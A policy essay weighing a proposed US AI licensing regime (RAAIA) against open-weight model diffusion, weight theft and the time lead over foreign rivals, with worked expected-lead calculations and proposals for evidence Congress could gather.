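A model is much harder to control once people can download it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a US ban would stop only legitimate American users. The article argues that open models should not be exempt, because people can strip safety features from closed models too. It calls for a ban on dangerous models that fail a mandatory review, but acknowledges that somebody still has to find a way to restrict access.

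RAAIA would put much of the burden on users, since it makes using a frontier model without a permit a misdemeanour. A hospital in Ohio that ran a Chinese frontier model to find weaknesses in its own network could be breaking the law, while a criminal gang abroad could run the same model freely. A ban would still deter large American companies and keep the model out of popular products, but it wouldn't keep the model from the people the law is mainly meant to stop.

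Current federal practice has the same gap. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models but so far doesn't cover open-source ones. American developers of closed models therefore already face more scrutiny than Chinese developers of open ones, and rejecting a licensing requirement wouldn't change that.

### Security, safety and the value of a lead

Supporters of licensing can reply that theft is the greatest threat to the lead over foreign rivals, because a rival that steals a model's weights catches up immediately. RAAIA's permits for hardware and weights both require protection against theft.

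Suppose an American model is six months ahead and has a 50% chance of being stolen, which would erase the lead. The expected lead is three months. If licensing delays the model by two months but reduces the chance of theft to 25%, the expected lead is still three months (75% of four). If the chance of theft without a licence is only 20%, the expected lead is 4.8 months, while a licence that prevented all theft would leave a lead of only four. With a six-month lead and a two-month delay, better security can justify the delay only if the chance of theft without a licence is above one in three.

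Congress could also require security without requiring a licence. S. 5616, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would make developers follow cybersecurity standards, and such standards don't depend on approving each release. This reply is therefore a good argument for regulating security, but it doesn't show that a licence is needed.

The other reply is that being first has little value if the model is unsafe. A commenter on a copy of thezvi's review, *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, accepted the danger but objected that RAAIA seems to treat America as the only place with computers. The commenter argued that other countries could build dangerous AI without an American licence, just as France built an impressive nuclear industry without America's nuclear regulator, and wanted diplomats to seek a worldwide agreement. Another reader answered that many countries would follow America's example, but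 the first commenter doubted that North Korea would.

Based on these measurements, if an American agency refuses to license a dangerous model and no other country does the same, a foreign model of similar ability will probably arrive four to seven months later. The delay is valuable mainly if people use it to fix software or negotiate. A shrinking lead weakens the argument against licensing, because America has less to lose by waiting, but it also weakens the argument for licensing, because a refusal gains less time.

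AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar for free. A permit that kept defenders waiting for 60 days would cut their preparation time from 4–7 months to 2–5 months. A conditional permit for vetted security teams would avoid this delay.

### What evidence would decide

Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024) reported that in July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised gathering more evidence before regulating open models. Some of that evidence should now be obtainable from the June 2026 export controls on Fable and Mythos, which unintentionally tested the effects of delay. If foreign customers moved to Chinese models and stayed with them after Fable was available again, Altman's argument is strong. If most came back within weeks, a 60-day review is less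 harmful than its critics claim.

The security argument depends on how often companies with and without outside inspection have their weights stolen. Intelligence agencies probably know more about this than the public, and Congress could ask them for a classified estimate before choosing between a licence and a plain security rule.

Researchers could compare attacks before and after a capable open-weight model is released. Axios reports that the security firm Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but researchers can't tell from one attack whether closed models would have served the attackers equally well. If serious attacks rise in the months after releases like GLM-5.3, and investigators keep finding open models behind them, a permit for the most capable weights will be much easier to defend. Otherwise, the advocates of outside defences will have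 the better argument.
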